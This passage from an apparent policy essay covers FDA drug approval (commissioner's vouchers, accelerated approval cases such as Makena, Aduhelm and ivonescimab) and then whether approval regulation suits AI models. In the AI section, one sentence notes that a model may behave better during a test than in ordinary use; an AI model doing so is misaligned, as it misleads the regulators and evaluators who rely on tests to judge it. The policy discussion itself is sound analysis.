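The choice of drugs was as contentious as the speed of the reviews. Companies applied with a statement of no more than 350 words, and a council of political appointees oversaw the reviews, which career scientists normally oversee. FDA staff rushed to prepare vouchers for Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk in time for a White House announcement that the two companies would cut the prices of their obesity drugs. Of the 22 drugs that received vouchers, 10 belonged to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House, according to a letter of protest from CSPI (2026), a consumer group. This arrangement gave the president a way to influence individual decisions that Congress had delegated to the agency's experts.

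The FDA issued the first nine vouchers in October 2025. One was for bitopertin, Disc Medicine's drug for erythropoietic protoporphyria, a rare inherited disease in which a molecule builds up in red blood cells and sunlight causes severe pain. In a trial with 75 patients, the higher dose had lowered the level of that molecule by about 40%.

In December the review team asked for more time, and Vinay Prasad signalled that he opposed the drug, although he headed a different division of the agency. The FDA rejected the drug in February 2026. Officials agreed that the trial had met its goal, but they called the fall in the molecule's level "relatively modest" and doubted that it would help patients. Patients whose levels fell did not clearly tolerate the sun better, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA rejects Disc's rare disease drug despite commissioner's voucher*.

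The decision had taken four months, twice the promised maximum. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, said the refusal showed that "the system works", since a faster review should not guarantee approval. Investment analysts complained that the FDA had accepted the company's evidence plan and then apparently changed its mind. BioSpace's *Disc's FDA Rejection Raises Questions About Commissioner's Vouchers* quotes both and notes that the agency knew about the weakness when it awarded the voucher.

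Disc was already running a larger trial that measured how long patients could spend in the light without pain. In October 2026 it announced that, compared with a placebo, bitopertin lowered the molecule by 41.4% and gave patients 12.2 more hours of pain-free time in the light (Smith 2026, *Bitopertin Meets All Endpoints in Phase 3 APOLLO Trial for EPP*). The company expects a new decision by mid-2027.

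The refusal now looks mistaken, because a fall of about the same size was accompanied by a real benefit. If the FDA approves the drug next year, patients will have waited about 16 months longer than necessary. The decision may still have been reasonable at the time, since officials could not see any such benefit in the smaller trial. But the case shows that a very short deadline can end in a refusal, an outcome that could not have appeared in the studies of approved drugs.

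The FDA also delayed its review of Tzield, a diabetes drug from the French company Sanofi. Reuters had reported two delays in January 2026, which RAPS's *This Week at FDA* identifies as those of Tzield and bitopertin. They were partly due to safety concerns, including the death of a patient who had taken one of the drugs. Tracy Beth Høeg, then the acting head of the drug centre, intervened in the Tzield review, which her successor confirmed in a June memo, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda, making many ‘uncomfortable’*. Sanofi reportedly asked the agency to take back its voucher for a faster review, presumably because it thought the ordinary reviewers would give the drug a fairer hearing.

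Makary, the programme's sponsor, resigned in May. At a public hearing in June, drug companies, doctors and patients' groups asked the FDA to explain how it chose and reviewed drugs. Pitts, who had defended the refusal of bitopertin, now wanted the agency to scrap the vouchers as redundant.

In November 2026 Reuters reported, citing six sources and internal documents, that the FDA had quietly shelved the voucher programme (Wingrove and Abutaleb, *La FDA aurait mis en suspens le programme de bons d'achat*, the French version of the story). The agency had awarded no vouchers since Makary left, and the council of political appointees had stopped working. Companies could still apply, but nobody processed the applications. The FDA denied ending the programme and told BioSpace that work on it was "ongoing" (*FDA’s commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton*).

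By then the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs, some of them at least eight months sooner than usual. The vouchers may not account for all of the time saved. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a professor of health policy at the University of Pennsylvania, told Reuters that many of the drugs could have used the FDA's existing fast routes. It is also too early to judge the drugs' safety, since Vioxx was on sale for five years before Merck withdrew it.

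Nine drugs with vouchers were still waiting for a decision in late November and may return to the ordinary timetable, according to Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews*. Two are versions of psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, for treating depression. Three days before the Reuters report, the company behind one of them had completed its application, expecting a review in one or two months.

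## Accelerated approval on early evidence

Deadlines and vouchers shorten only the FDA's review. Accelerated approval shortens the much longer wait for trial results, and it allowed RP1 to be sold before its confirmatory trial had finished. The idea came out of the AIDS epidemic, when many patients could not expect to live until the usual evidence was available.

### The protests of 1988

By late 1988 AIDS had killed 45,000 people in the United States, and the FDA had approved only one antiviral drug against it, AZT. According to The Nation's *AIDS Movement Seizes Control*, testing and approving a drug took eight to ten years, about three times as long as the average person with HIV had left to live. On 11 October about 1,000 protesters shut down the FDA's headquarters in Maryland for the day.

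The activists wanted better trials as well as faster access. Mark Harrington of the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP), which led the campaign, thought the FDA was not nearly tough enough on drug companies. Another member, Jim Eigo, argued that giving placebos to people at risk of death was unethical and bad science. Three major trials had recently collapsed because too few patients would take the risk. Those who joined often took black-market drugs as well, which made the results harder to interpret.

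The FDA began to allow wider access to drugs still in testing. Under a scheme called the parallel track, 16,000 people received the HIV drug ddI from 1989. By 1992 trials had shown that it helped modestly and, in rare cases, caused fatal inflammation of the pancreas. Treatment Action Group's *Access Versus Answers*, a retrospective by AIDS activists, concludes that a much larger trial could have settled the matter in six months instead of three years. In The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*, other veterans of the campaign recall that they pushed for accelerated approval but soon realised they also needed rigorous evidence that the drugs worked.

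### The 1992 rule

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for how patients feel, how well they function and how long they live. Tumour shrinkage is one example. Trials of HIV drugs used another, the number of CD4 cells, which are the immune cells that the virus destroys. Doctors can often measure a surrogate within months, while a difference in survival may take years to appear.

The FDA had already approved drugs for high blood pressure based on a surrogate, lower blood pressure, but trials had given it very good evidence that this prevented strokes. The FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992) required only that a surrogate be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The disease had to be serious or life-threatening, and the drug had to offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments.

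After approval, the company must run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit. If they do, the FDA converts the accelerated approval to a regular one. If they do not, or if the company fails to pursue the trial diligently, the FDA can withdraw the approval through a quicker procedure than it uses for other drugs. The agency expected these trials to usually be under way by the time it approved a drug, but did not require it.

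Paul Leber, who directed the FDA's review of nervous system drugs, objected that the rule relied on "the speculations of experts" about unproven surrogates. According to Pharma Intelligence's *FDA Accelerated Approval Reg Is Inconsistent With FD&C Act*, Leber could not reconcile this with the legal requirement for substantial evidence. The agency replied that companies would still have to prove an effect on the surrogate in well-controlled trials, and that deciding whether an effect matters to patients always takes judgment.

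The FDA admitted the danger, citing heart drugs that suppressed irregular beats very effectively. When researchers tested whether these drugs also prevented deaths, more of the patients who took them died than of those who didn't. Congress wrote accelerated approval into law in 2012. Neither the law nor the FDA has ever specified what probability counts as "reasonably likely".

### When the FDA can change its mind

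The regulator in Carpenter's model waits partly to avoid the embarrassment of withdrawing a drug later. Accelerated approval should reduce that embarrassment, since everyone knows from the start that the benefit is unconfirmed. It should also limit the harm from a mistaken approval, which lowers the approval threshold.

Suppose a drug would stay on sale for 15 years, its confirmatory trial takes three years, and a bad drug does as much harm in a year as a good one does good. If the FDA could never withdraw the drug, approving it now instead of waiting for the trial would bring three extra years of benefit if the drug is good, but 15 years of harm if it is bad. With p as the chance that the drug is good, the FDA should approve it now only if

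p × 3 > (1 − p) × 15,

or p > 0.83. If the FDA withdraws bad drugs as soon as the trial ends, the harm lasts only three years and the threshold falls to 0.5. For an official who weighs mistaken approvals four times too heavily, it falls from 0.95 to 0.8.

Most of this advantage disappears if bad drugs stay on the market. If a bad drug remains on sale for 12 years, as one did, the threshold for an unbiased official rises back to 0.8.

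Early approval can slow the collection of further evidence. As with off-label uses, companies have less reason to finish a trial when they can already sell the drug. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) points out that patients also become less willing to join a trial once they can get the drug from their own doctors.

Officials can also get more blame for withdrawing a drug than they would have for refusing to approve it, because patients already taking the drug know what they are losing, and some believe it is keeping them alive.

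### What became of the drugs

*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), counts 278 accelerated approvals through 2021. RAPS's *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval* gives the number that had completed trials.

Most accelerated approvals in recent years have been for cancer drugs, and two studies have tracked them. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers approvals from 1992 to 2022. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) covers those from 2013 to 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. Both count each use of a drug separately, because the FDA may approve the same drug for several cancers.

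| | All drugs, 1992–2021 | Cancer, 1992–2022 | Cancer, 2013–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approvals | 278 | 166 | 46 |
| Converted (for all drugs, trials completed) | 139 (50%) | 102 (61%) | 29 (63%) |
| Withdrawn | 35 (13%) | 30 (18%) | 10 (22%) |
| Still unconfirmed | 104 (37%) | 34 (20%) | 7 (15%) |

In the longer cancer study, conversion took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal 3.8 years. Those medians exclude drugs that had not yet been converted or withdrawn. Of the 104 unconfirmed approvals in the first column, 35 had at least one overdue trial, and four had trials between five and nearly 12 years late. One of the four was Proamatine, a drug for low blood pressure that the FDA approved in 1996, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *OIG*. From 2018 to 2021, Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, spent more than $18 billion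 on drugs with overdue trials.

Starting the confirmatory trial early seems to speed conversion to regular approval. Tibau and colleagues found that conversion took a median of 2.8 years when the trial was already under way at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.6 years when it was not. Drugs that lengthened life also converted faster, in 2.2 years compared with 3.7 for the rest, so a long wait is a reason to doubt a drug.

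Conversion does not always mean that a drug has helped patients live longer or better. Of the 46 cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017, 20 (43%) had shown either benefit, 19 (41%) had not, and seven had no results yet. Yet the FDA had converted 29. Liu and colleagues also examined all 48 conversions among the approvals from 2013 to 2023. The FDA based 19 on longer survival. For another 28 it again relied on a surrogate, which was slower growth of the cancer in 21 cases and tumour shrinkage in seven. It made the remaining conversion despite a negative trial.

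Converting an accelerated approval to a regular one also makes it harder for the FDA to get further trials finished on time or to withdraw the drug, Cliff said in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024).

BioCentury's *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice* attacks the study, arguing that the shortage of survival evidence is unsurprising. The argument has some merit, because patients in a trial's comparison group can often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which narrows any difference in survival. Only 35 of the 102 confirmatory trials that Tibau and colleagues examined reported on quality of life, so some drugs may have improved it without anyone checking. The 41% is therefore the share of approvals without a proven benefit, and some of those drugs may work. But confirmatory trials are meant to settle that question, and after five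 years many had not.

Withdrawals seem to have become faster. The time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years for cancer approvals in 2013 to 3.6 years for those in 2017. Part of that fall is due to when the study ended, because a drug approved in 2017 could not have been on the market for 9.9 years by then.

### Life-years gained from early access

Counting approvals treats a drug that transformed the outlook for melanoma the same as one that hardly anyone used. Two studies counted life-years instead.

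The larger estimate comes from a study that the drug company Johnson & Johnson promotes as its own research. According to the company's *Cancer patients need more time*, accelerated approval gave about 911,000 American cancer patients roughly 263,000 extra life-years between 2006 and 2022, an average of three and a half months each.

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025), an academic study, looked at Medicare patients and 90 cancer approvals from 2012 to 2020. It estimated how many people used each drug between its accelerated approval and its conversion to regular approval or withdrawal, then applied the survival results from trials. About 179,000 patients gained an estimated 76,000 life-years, an average of five months each. This independent estimate of the benefit per patient is higher than the industry's.

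The benefit was very uneven across approvals. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68% of the life-years. Another 41 produced none, and four appear to have shortened lives. More patients received drugs with no survival benefit (48%) than drugs with one (45%).

Some of the assumptions raise the estimate and others lower it. Naci and colleagues credited all use of the melanoma drug nivolumab to the purpose for which it worked best, which may overstate the gain, but they also counted drugs without survival data as useless, which may understate it. They assumed that without accelerated approval, patients would have waited until the date of conversion, though a company that could not yet sell its drug might have finished its trial sooner.

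Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per life-year saved. Whether that was worthwhile depends on the value of a life-year, which Philipson and colleagues put at $100,000 to $300,000 in their study of the fee law. Much of the money also went to drug companies as profit, which that study counted as a gain. Limiting early access to 17 months, the typical length of a confirmatory trial, would have cut the cost to about $179,000 per life-year. Accelerated approval probably saved a great many life-years, and prompt trials would have lowered the cost of each.

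### Makena

The HHS inspector general also examined how the FDA had reached its decisions on 24 drugs. *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) found cause for concern in three of them: Makena, eteplirsen and Aduhelm. Investigators had picked ten of the 24 because people they interviewed were worried about them, so the rate among all accelerated approvals is probably lower than one in eight.

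The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature birth, based on a single trial in which fewer women gave birth before a certain week of pregnancy. Reviewers had twice declined to support the drug and agreed in the third round partly because a confirmatory trial would address their remaining doubts.

That trial failed in 2019, showing no benefit to patients and no effect even on the surrogate. An advisory committee then voted 9 to 7 to withdraw the drug. The company refused to withdraw it, arguing that women had no alternative. The FDA announced in October 2020 that it intended to withdraw the approval, and the company asked for a hearing. At the hearing two years later, the committee voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal, and the FDA finally withdrew the approval in April 2023.

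Makena was on sale for 12 years, including more than three after its trial failed. Medicaid alone spent nearly $700 million on it between 2018 and 2021. The FDA wanted to reverse its approval and had the evidence to do so, but the procedure allowed the company to keep selling the drug for years.

### Eteplirsen

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy lack dystrophin, a protein that muscles need, and the disease eventually kills them. Sarepta's drug eteplirsen makes the body produce a shortened version of the protein. People with a milder form of muscular dystrophy typically have 10–50% of the normal amount of dystrophin, and key FDA staff thought a drug would need to reach at least 10% to be reasonably likely to help. Patients who took eteplirsen had less than 1%.

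The review team wanted to refuse the drug, and the advisory committee voted 8 to 6 that the evidence was insufficient. Three of the six dissenters were consumer and patient representatives. The director of the FDA's drug centre overruled the team, calling for "the greatest flexibility possible" for a fatal disease with no good treatment. The director also argued that without approval, Sarepta would run out of money for research on this drug and others like it. The official who had led the review formally disputed the decision, but the commissioner upheld the approval in 2016.

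The director accepted a very weak surrogate endpoint partly to keep a company in business, a reason unrelated to whether the drug works. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that FDA officials always lean towards refusal.

The decision also lowered the standard for later drugs. Between 2019 and 2021 the FDA approved three similar drugs based on similar effects. The clinical reviewer of one of them did not think the evidence clearly met the standard but felt bound by the earlier approvals. Eteplirsen's confirmatory trial was due in 2021 and is late. In November 2025 Sarepta published the results of trials of two of the later drugs, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues. After 96 weeks, patients who took them did not climb stairs significantly better than patients on a placebo. The company still planned to ask for full approval.

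Sarepta's gene therapy for the same disease, Elevidys, shows how hard it can be to take a drug away. In its confirmatory trial, treated patients improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale, compared with 1.9 points for patients on a placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The FDA granted full approval anyway for patients who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not. Several patients then died of liver failure, and the agency demanded that Sarepta stop shipping the drug. Parents campaigned to get it back, and the FDA relented for patients who could walk.

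### Aduhelm

Biogen tested Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, in two identical trials. It stopped both early because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. When the remaining data came in, one trial showed slower mental decline and the other did not.

Biogen applied for ordinary approval. Ten of the advisory committee's 11 members voted against accepting the successful trial as primary evidence that the drug worked, and one was uncertain. The FDA then turned to a surrogate, the amount of amyloid plaque in the brain, which Aduhelm reduced. It never asked the committee whether this reduction justified accelerated approval. The FDA's statisticians opposed any approval and saw no compelling link between plaque and benefit to patients, but several senior officials supported it, citing the great need for a treatment.

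When the FDA approved the drug in June 2021, three committee members resigned. A congressional investigation found that FDA officials and Biogen met at least 40 times in the year they were re-examining the data together. The FDA's file on the drug records five of those meetings.

Biogen priced Aduhelm at $56,000 a year. In 2022 Medicare limited coverage to patients in certain trials. In 2024 Biogen stopped selling the drug and ended the confirmatory trial, leaving unresolved the question the FDA had postponed, whether the drug helped patients.

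The surrogate has since predicted benefit better than the critics expected. Lecanemab, another drug that clears plaque, received accelerated approval in January 2023, and its confirmatory trial verified a benefit to patients that same year. As with bitopertin, officials could not have known this when they decided on Aduhelm. Lecanemab's success also does not show that Aduhelm worked. The main objection to the Aduhelm decision was that the FDA relied on a surrogate after two trials had measured what mattered to patients and produced conflicting results, and that objection still stands.

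### The 2022 law

The dispute over Aduhelm led Congress to change the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and it can withdraw approvals through a faster procedure. Companies must report on their trials every 180 days instead of once a year, and a council of senior FDA officials is supposed to keep decisions consistent.

The agency has since issued guidance on how it will use these powers. It counts a trial as under way if the company has begun enrolling patients, is making progress and has set a realistic completion date. Companies must state on the label that a drug's benefit is uncertain. For cancer drugs, the FDA prefers randomised trials and will accept a single trial for both stages, which measures the surrogate early and survival later. This design avoids the problem of recruiting patients once the drug is on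 sale.

The best evidence that withdrawals have become quicker is Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. Companies have formally contested only three withdrawals. Under the old procedure, the FDA took 11 months to withdraw Avastin's approval for breast cancer and 30 months to withdraw Makena's. It withdrew Pepaxto's in seven months under the new procedure.

Withdrawals have also become more common. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the FDA withdrew six accelerated approvals for cancer between 1999 and 2021, and has withdrawn 25 since. The law cannot account for all of the increase, which began before Congress acted. Across all diseases, 18 of the 35 withdrawals that the inspector general had counted by 2022 came after January 2021. Most companies now give up an approval when the FDA asks.

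The agency still makes exceptions. In September 2025 it granted accelerated approval to Forzinity for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that affects fewer than 150 Americans. The confirmatory trial had not started, and the company had until early 2026 to begin enrolling patients. The company had planned to pay for the trial by selling a voucher for faster review that it would receive on approval. If the FDA had strictly required the trial to start before approval, the company would not have had the money to run it.

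A failed trial does not always lead to a quick withdrawal. Ocaliva, a liver drug that received accelerated approval in 2016, failed its confirmatory trial, and in 2024 the FDA refused to grant it full approval. The agency left the drug on sale while it considered more data, then asked the company to withdraw it in 2025 after finding further safety problems.

The new council has been a weak check so far. It met twice in 2023 and produced a one-page report. The inspector general recommended that the FDA define which applications the council must advise on, and the FDA declined.

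### Ivonescimab and the meaning of benefit

Much of the argument over cancer drugs concerns progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows by a set amount or the patient dies. It is quicker to measure than overall survival, and delaying the cancer's growth may be valuable in itself. But a drug can slow tumours without lengthening lives, especially if it is toxic. Avastin received accelerated approval for breast cancer in 2008 based on progression-free survival, but four confirmatory trials then found no benefit. Kaltenboeck and colleagues attribute its failure to extend life partly to deaths caused by the treatment.

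On 15 November 2026 the American company Summit Therapeutics announced that the FDA had refused its lung cancer drug ivonescimab. The drug was for patients whose tumours had a mutation in the EGFR gene and had resisted a targeted treatment. In Summit's trial, patients who took ivonescimab with chemotherapy went a median of 6.8 months before their cancer grew or they died, compared with 4.4 months for those on chemotherapy alone, according to IBTimes UK's *FDA Rejects Promising Lung Cancer Drug* (2026). Patients in the ivonescimab group lived for a median of 16.8 months, compared with 14 months for the others.

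BioSpace's *Summit's ivonescimab optimism meets FDA scrutiny* reports that the difference in survival narrowly missed the trial's standard. The p-value was 0.057 and had to be below 0.0448. In one-sided terms, a drug with no effect would do this well about 2.9% of the time, and the trial allowed 2.2%. The result would have easily passed the much looser standard that Montazerhodjat and Lo's disease-burden calculation favours for lung cancer.

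That calculation assumes the patients in a trial resemble those who will take the drug. In this trial, 93% of the cases in which cancer grew or a patient died were among people enrolled in China. Among Western patients, the risk of death was at first almost the same with or without the drug. Longer follow-up suggested a 24% lower risk, but there were only 165 patients, so the true effect could have been anything from a 48% reduction to a 10% increase. The FDA had warned Summit about the Chinese enrolment in March 2023 and again in May 2025.

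Summit Therapeutics does not appear to have sought accelerated approval. The company did not mention it when announcing the refusal, and described an application based on a completed phase 3 trial with survival as one of its two main measures. Accelerated approval would also have fit poorly, because the trial had already measured survival, and relying on progression instead would have repeated what the FDA did with Aduhelm.

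BioSpace's *FDA's Summit rejection puts PD-1xVEGF class on notice to establish overall survival* interpreted the decision as making longer survival the standard for approving cancer drugs. The FDA's letter, published two days later, is less absolute. It calls the delay in progression "modest" given the drug's added risks and asks for a new trial. That trial could succeed on overall survival, progression-free survival or another measure of clinical benefit, according to BioSpace's *Summit's rejection letter reveals FDA's deeper concerns about trial design, safety*. The agency had also accepted slower progression in 21 of the 48 conversions that Liu and colleagues examined.

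The refusal was defensible because of the doubts about Western patients, but it may still prove mistaken. Summit had estimated that more than 14,000 Americans a year would be eligible for the drug, and doctors in China have been able to prescribe it for this use since 2024. Two weeks after the refusal, Summit reported that ivonescimab had beaten Keytruda, the world's best-selling cancer drug, in a trial on a different group of lung cancer patients, where the measure was again progression-free survival.

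## How mistaken approvals and refusals differ between drugs and AI models

When the FDA refused ivonescimab, its reviewers knew which molecule they were judging, which patients would take it, and how long patients in a trial had lived with and without it. They could also have withdrawn a mistaken approval later. An official who reviews an AI model before public release may have none of these advantages. Mistakenly approving or refusing a model may also cause larger losses, because a general-purpose model has more uses than any drug and more ways to do harm.

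### What a drug reviewer can rely on

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask what approval regulation needs in order to work and whether those conditions exist for AI. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. They take no position on whether the FDA is too strict.

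A regulator first needs a clearly defined product. A drug is the same molecule in every pill, so the FDA can combine data from thousands of patients. An AI model is easier to change. A customer can train it further on new examples or connect it to software that gives it new abilities, and either step can alter its risks. The regulator must decide how much change makes a new product. Carpenter warned in an earlier essay, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that a broad definition could bring in so many models that reviewers would miss dangers, while a narrow one would let some dangerous models escape review.

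The FDA also judges a drug for a stated use, but developers of general-purpose AI models seldom make claims specific enough to test, and nobody can list everything people will do with the models.

Drug trials work well partly because doctors know what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, and researchers have spent decades learning how to measure the damage and estimate its likelihood. With AI, people can name some possible harms but cannot give them probabilities, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty. There may also be harms that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell point out that testers tend to check for dangers they have already thought of. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

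Most of the harm from a drug falls on the people who take it, although thalidomide's worst victims were unborn children. Someone can use an AI model to harm people in another country, so Carpenter and Ezell think common international rules matter more for AI than for drugs. Unlike a drug that goes unused after failing its trials, a model can be dangerous without being released, because a thief could copy its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it elsewhere. A regulator might therefore need to approve a model's training as well as its release, much as the FDA must clear a drug before human trials.

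### Why approval might still work

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. The FDA also lacked some of these advantages at first. Under the 1906 law, the government could act against most drugs only after they were on sale, and the science of drug testing developed alongside the later rules. Regulators could learn in the same way from simple reporting requirements for AI companies. European countries once had looser drug rules than the United States, but they moved towards the American standard instead of weakening it.

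Training the most advanced models also takes so much computing power that few companies can afford it, and the operators of large data centres may notice when someone tries. This makes it harder to develop such models in secret, though cheaper training methods would weaken that protection.

The weakness in this argument is that the FDA gained its powers after disasters the country could recover from. Carpenter and Ezell concede that gradual learning is a poor plan if the first serious accident is hard to recover from. They think the greatest obstacles are enforcing the rules and the lack of established warning signs for a catastrophe.

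Another reason to consider an approval gate, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), is that it makes companies produce evidence. A drug company pays for trials because it cannot sell the drug without them. A large technology company can treat a fine as a routine expense, but it could not ignore a rule that kept its product off the market. The institute, a research group that often criticises the industry, does not say whether the United States needs a new AI agency. It thinks the FDA's methods suit particular applications better than the general-purpose models they are built on.

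The evidence on stents and off-label prescribing supports the AI Now Institute's main point. The institute adds that AI testing concentrates on dangers and that companies are rarely asked to show that their products do any good. A regulator that has evidence only about risks cannot weigh them against benefits.

An approval rule also determines who must find the evidence. Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, another research group, made this point in an interview by Hendrix (2023), also titled *An FDA for AI?*. Britain's AI Safety Institute had early access to some models, but it had to look for the dangers itself, whereas a drug company must show that its product is safe. Dunlop's co-author, Merlin Stein, conceded that the FDA's approach mainly catches risks that trials can reveal.

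A regulator loses much of its leverage over a company once it has approved the product. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had committed to 85 further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments.

### The case that delay costs more

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering releasing advanced models only once they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". Thierer and Chilson (2026), in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, replied that this would create an invisible graveyard across the whole economy. A drug treats one disease or a few, but the same AI model might help people read medical scans, detect fraud and find security flaws. Refusing to approve it would hold back all those uses. They also expect approval to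 favour large companies that can pay for lawyers and withstand delays, as seems to have happened with drugs after 1962.

Their argument about time is less convincing. They contrast the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with AI models that "come and go in just 10-15 months", but the FDA's review takes up only 6 to 12 months of that time. Even that would be far too slow for a model that its maker will replace within about a year.

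A shorter review would do less harm than they suggest, because customers would still have the previous model. Suppose a company produces a better model every 12 months and each one waits three months for approval. Customers then spend a quarter of the time using the older model while a better one is under review. They lose the improvement between the two, which could be large when progress is fast but is less than the whole value of AI. Rapid replacement also limits the damage from refusing a single model, since a successor will soon be ready for review.

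In *The costs of caution*, the journalist Kelsey Piper makes a more ambitious estimate of the harm delay could do. About 150,000 people die each day, and sufficiently advanced medicine could in some sense prevent nearly all of those deaths. Tens of thousands of leading researchers now work on medical problems, and AI that could do their work might supply the equivalent of hundreds of millions. If such AI arrived, Piper thinks, someone who had expected a cure for cancer in 2200 should see a good chance of one within years. Piper's grandparents are in their nineties, and hastening AI may be their best hope of living much longer. Piper still wants AI development to slow down, because the risk of an unrecoverable catastrophe seems too high.

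If 150,000 people die each day, a three-month delay to a technology that could prevent every death would lead to nearly 14 million deaths. Like the highest estimates for beta-blockers, that figure assumes that everyone would benefit immediately. If a new model prevented one death in a thousand, the same delay would lead to about 14,000 deaths. That would still be a terrible loss, but nobody has shown that any particular model would prevent even that many.

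More researchers would not remove every bottleneck either. Commenters on *The costs of caution* pointed to the COVID-19 vaccines, which scientists designed quickly but still had to test and manufacture. One reader replied that advanced AI might find reliable ways to check drugs without human trials. The physician Emilia Javorsky disputes the promise that superintelligence will cure cancer, arguing in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer* (2026) that companies use this promise to justify a dangerous race.

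The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates how much risk it would be worth taking to get AI far more capable than people. Without it, he assumes, the average person alive today has 40 years left. With it, medicine could stop ageing and keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for an average of about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when

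(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so any risk below 97.1% would be acceptable. If the AI extended life to only 60 more years, the limit would be 33.3%.

This compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then allows the risk to fall while safety researchers work, which can make waiting worthwhile. The table gives some of the waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Fall in risk per year of waiting | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
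|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The percentages in the first column are relative reductions, so a 10% fall lowers a 50% risk to 45% in the first year. Waits are short when safety research is very fast, because little of the danger remains after a year or two. When the research is very slow, waiting often reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime.

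Some of the model's results change completely with its assumptions. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch at once. If people also value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, it is again best to launch at once.

The results also depend on counting only people alive now. Bostrom acknowledges that his earlier work, which included future generations, could justify very long delays. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not argue that the narrower view is correct. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances.

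Bostrom's figures apply to a single, transformative launch, so they cannot be used to estimate the benefit of an ordinary new model. But they show that a very large possible harm does not by itself settle whether to approve a launch if the possible benefit is also very large.

### The case that a mistaken release costs more

The AIDS activists of 1988 could argue that dying patients should be free to try a risky drug. That argument is much weaker when the risk falls on other people. The AI Now Institute notes that the buyer of an AI system is often an employer or an insurer, and that the people it is used to judge usually cannot opt out. Nobody could opt out of superintelligence, which a reader of Piper's essay compared to a flight that everyone has to board.

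In Bostrom's model, an early AI launch is better for the old and the sick, who may not live to see a later one, while the young and healthy do better by waiting. Wardell and Lasagna wanted doctors to weigh a drug's risks for each patient, but the launch of a technology that affects everyone at once can't be decided separately for each person.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can reverse a release by switching the model off, which is easier than recalling a drug from every pharmacy. But if the company has published the weights for anyone to download, it cannot get the copies back.

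As with accelerated approval, the threshold depends on how soon a mistake can be reversed. Suppose three more months of testing would reveal whether a model is good, and a bad model does as much harm each month as a good one does good. If the company will switch off a model that fails the tests, the approval threshold is 0.5. If people can download the model and the copies keep doing harm for five years, the threshold rises to 60/63, or about 0.95. The harm might fade sooner if better defences appear, but the difference is large enough that a reviewer should treat the two kinds of release differently.

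Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, then use what it learns to release the model publicly or withdraw it. In their analysis, this works better than taxing companies for expected harm, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each one believes. The policy makes use of the ability to reverse a release, but withdrawing a model is of little use once outsiders have copies.

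The gravest possible harm is a catastrophe that kills a large share of humanity. The legal scholar John McGinnis thinks AI's benefits make "an overwhelming case" against regulating it now for such risks. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which quotes McGinnis, replies with the precautionary principle in international law. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, states should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against irreversible damage. That principle supports cheap precautions, but it is a weaker guide to whether a review's benefits justify delaying valuable products. Carpenter and Ezell warn that being able to imagine the end of the world does not justify the most restrictive rule available.

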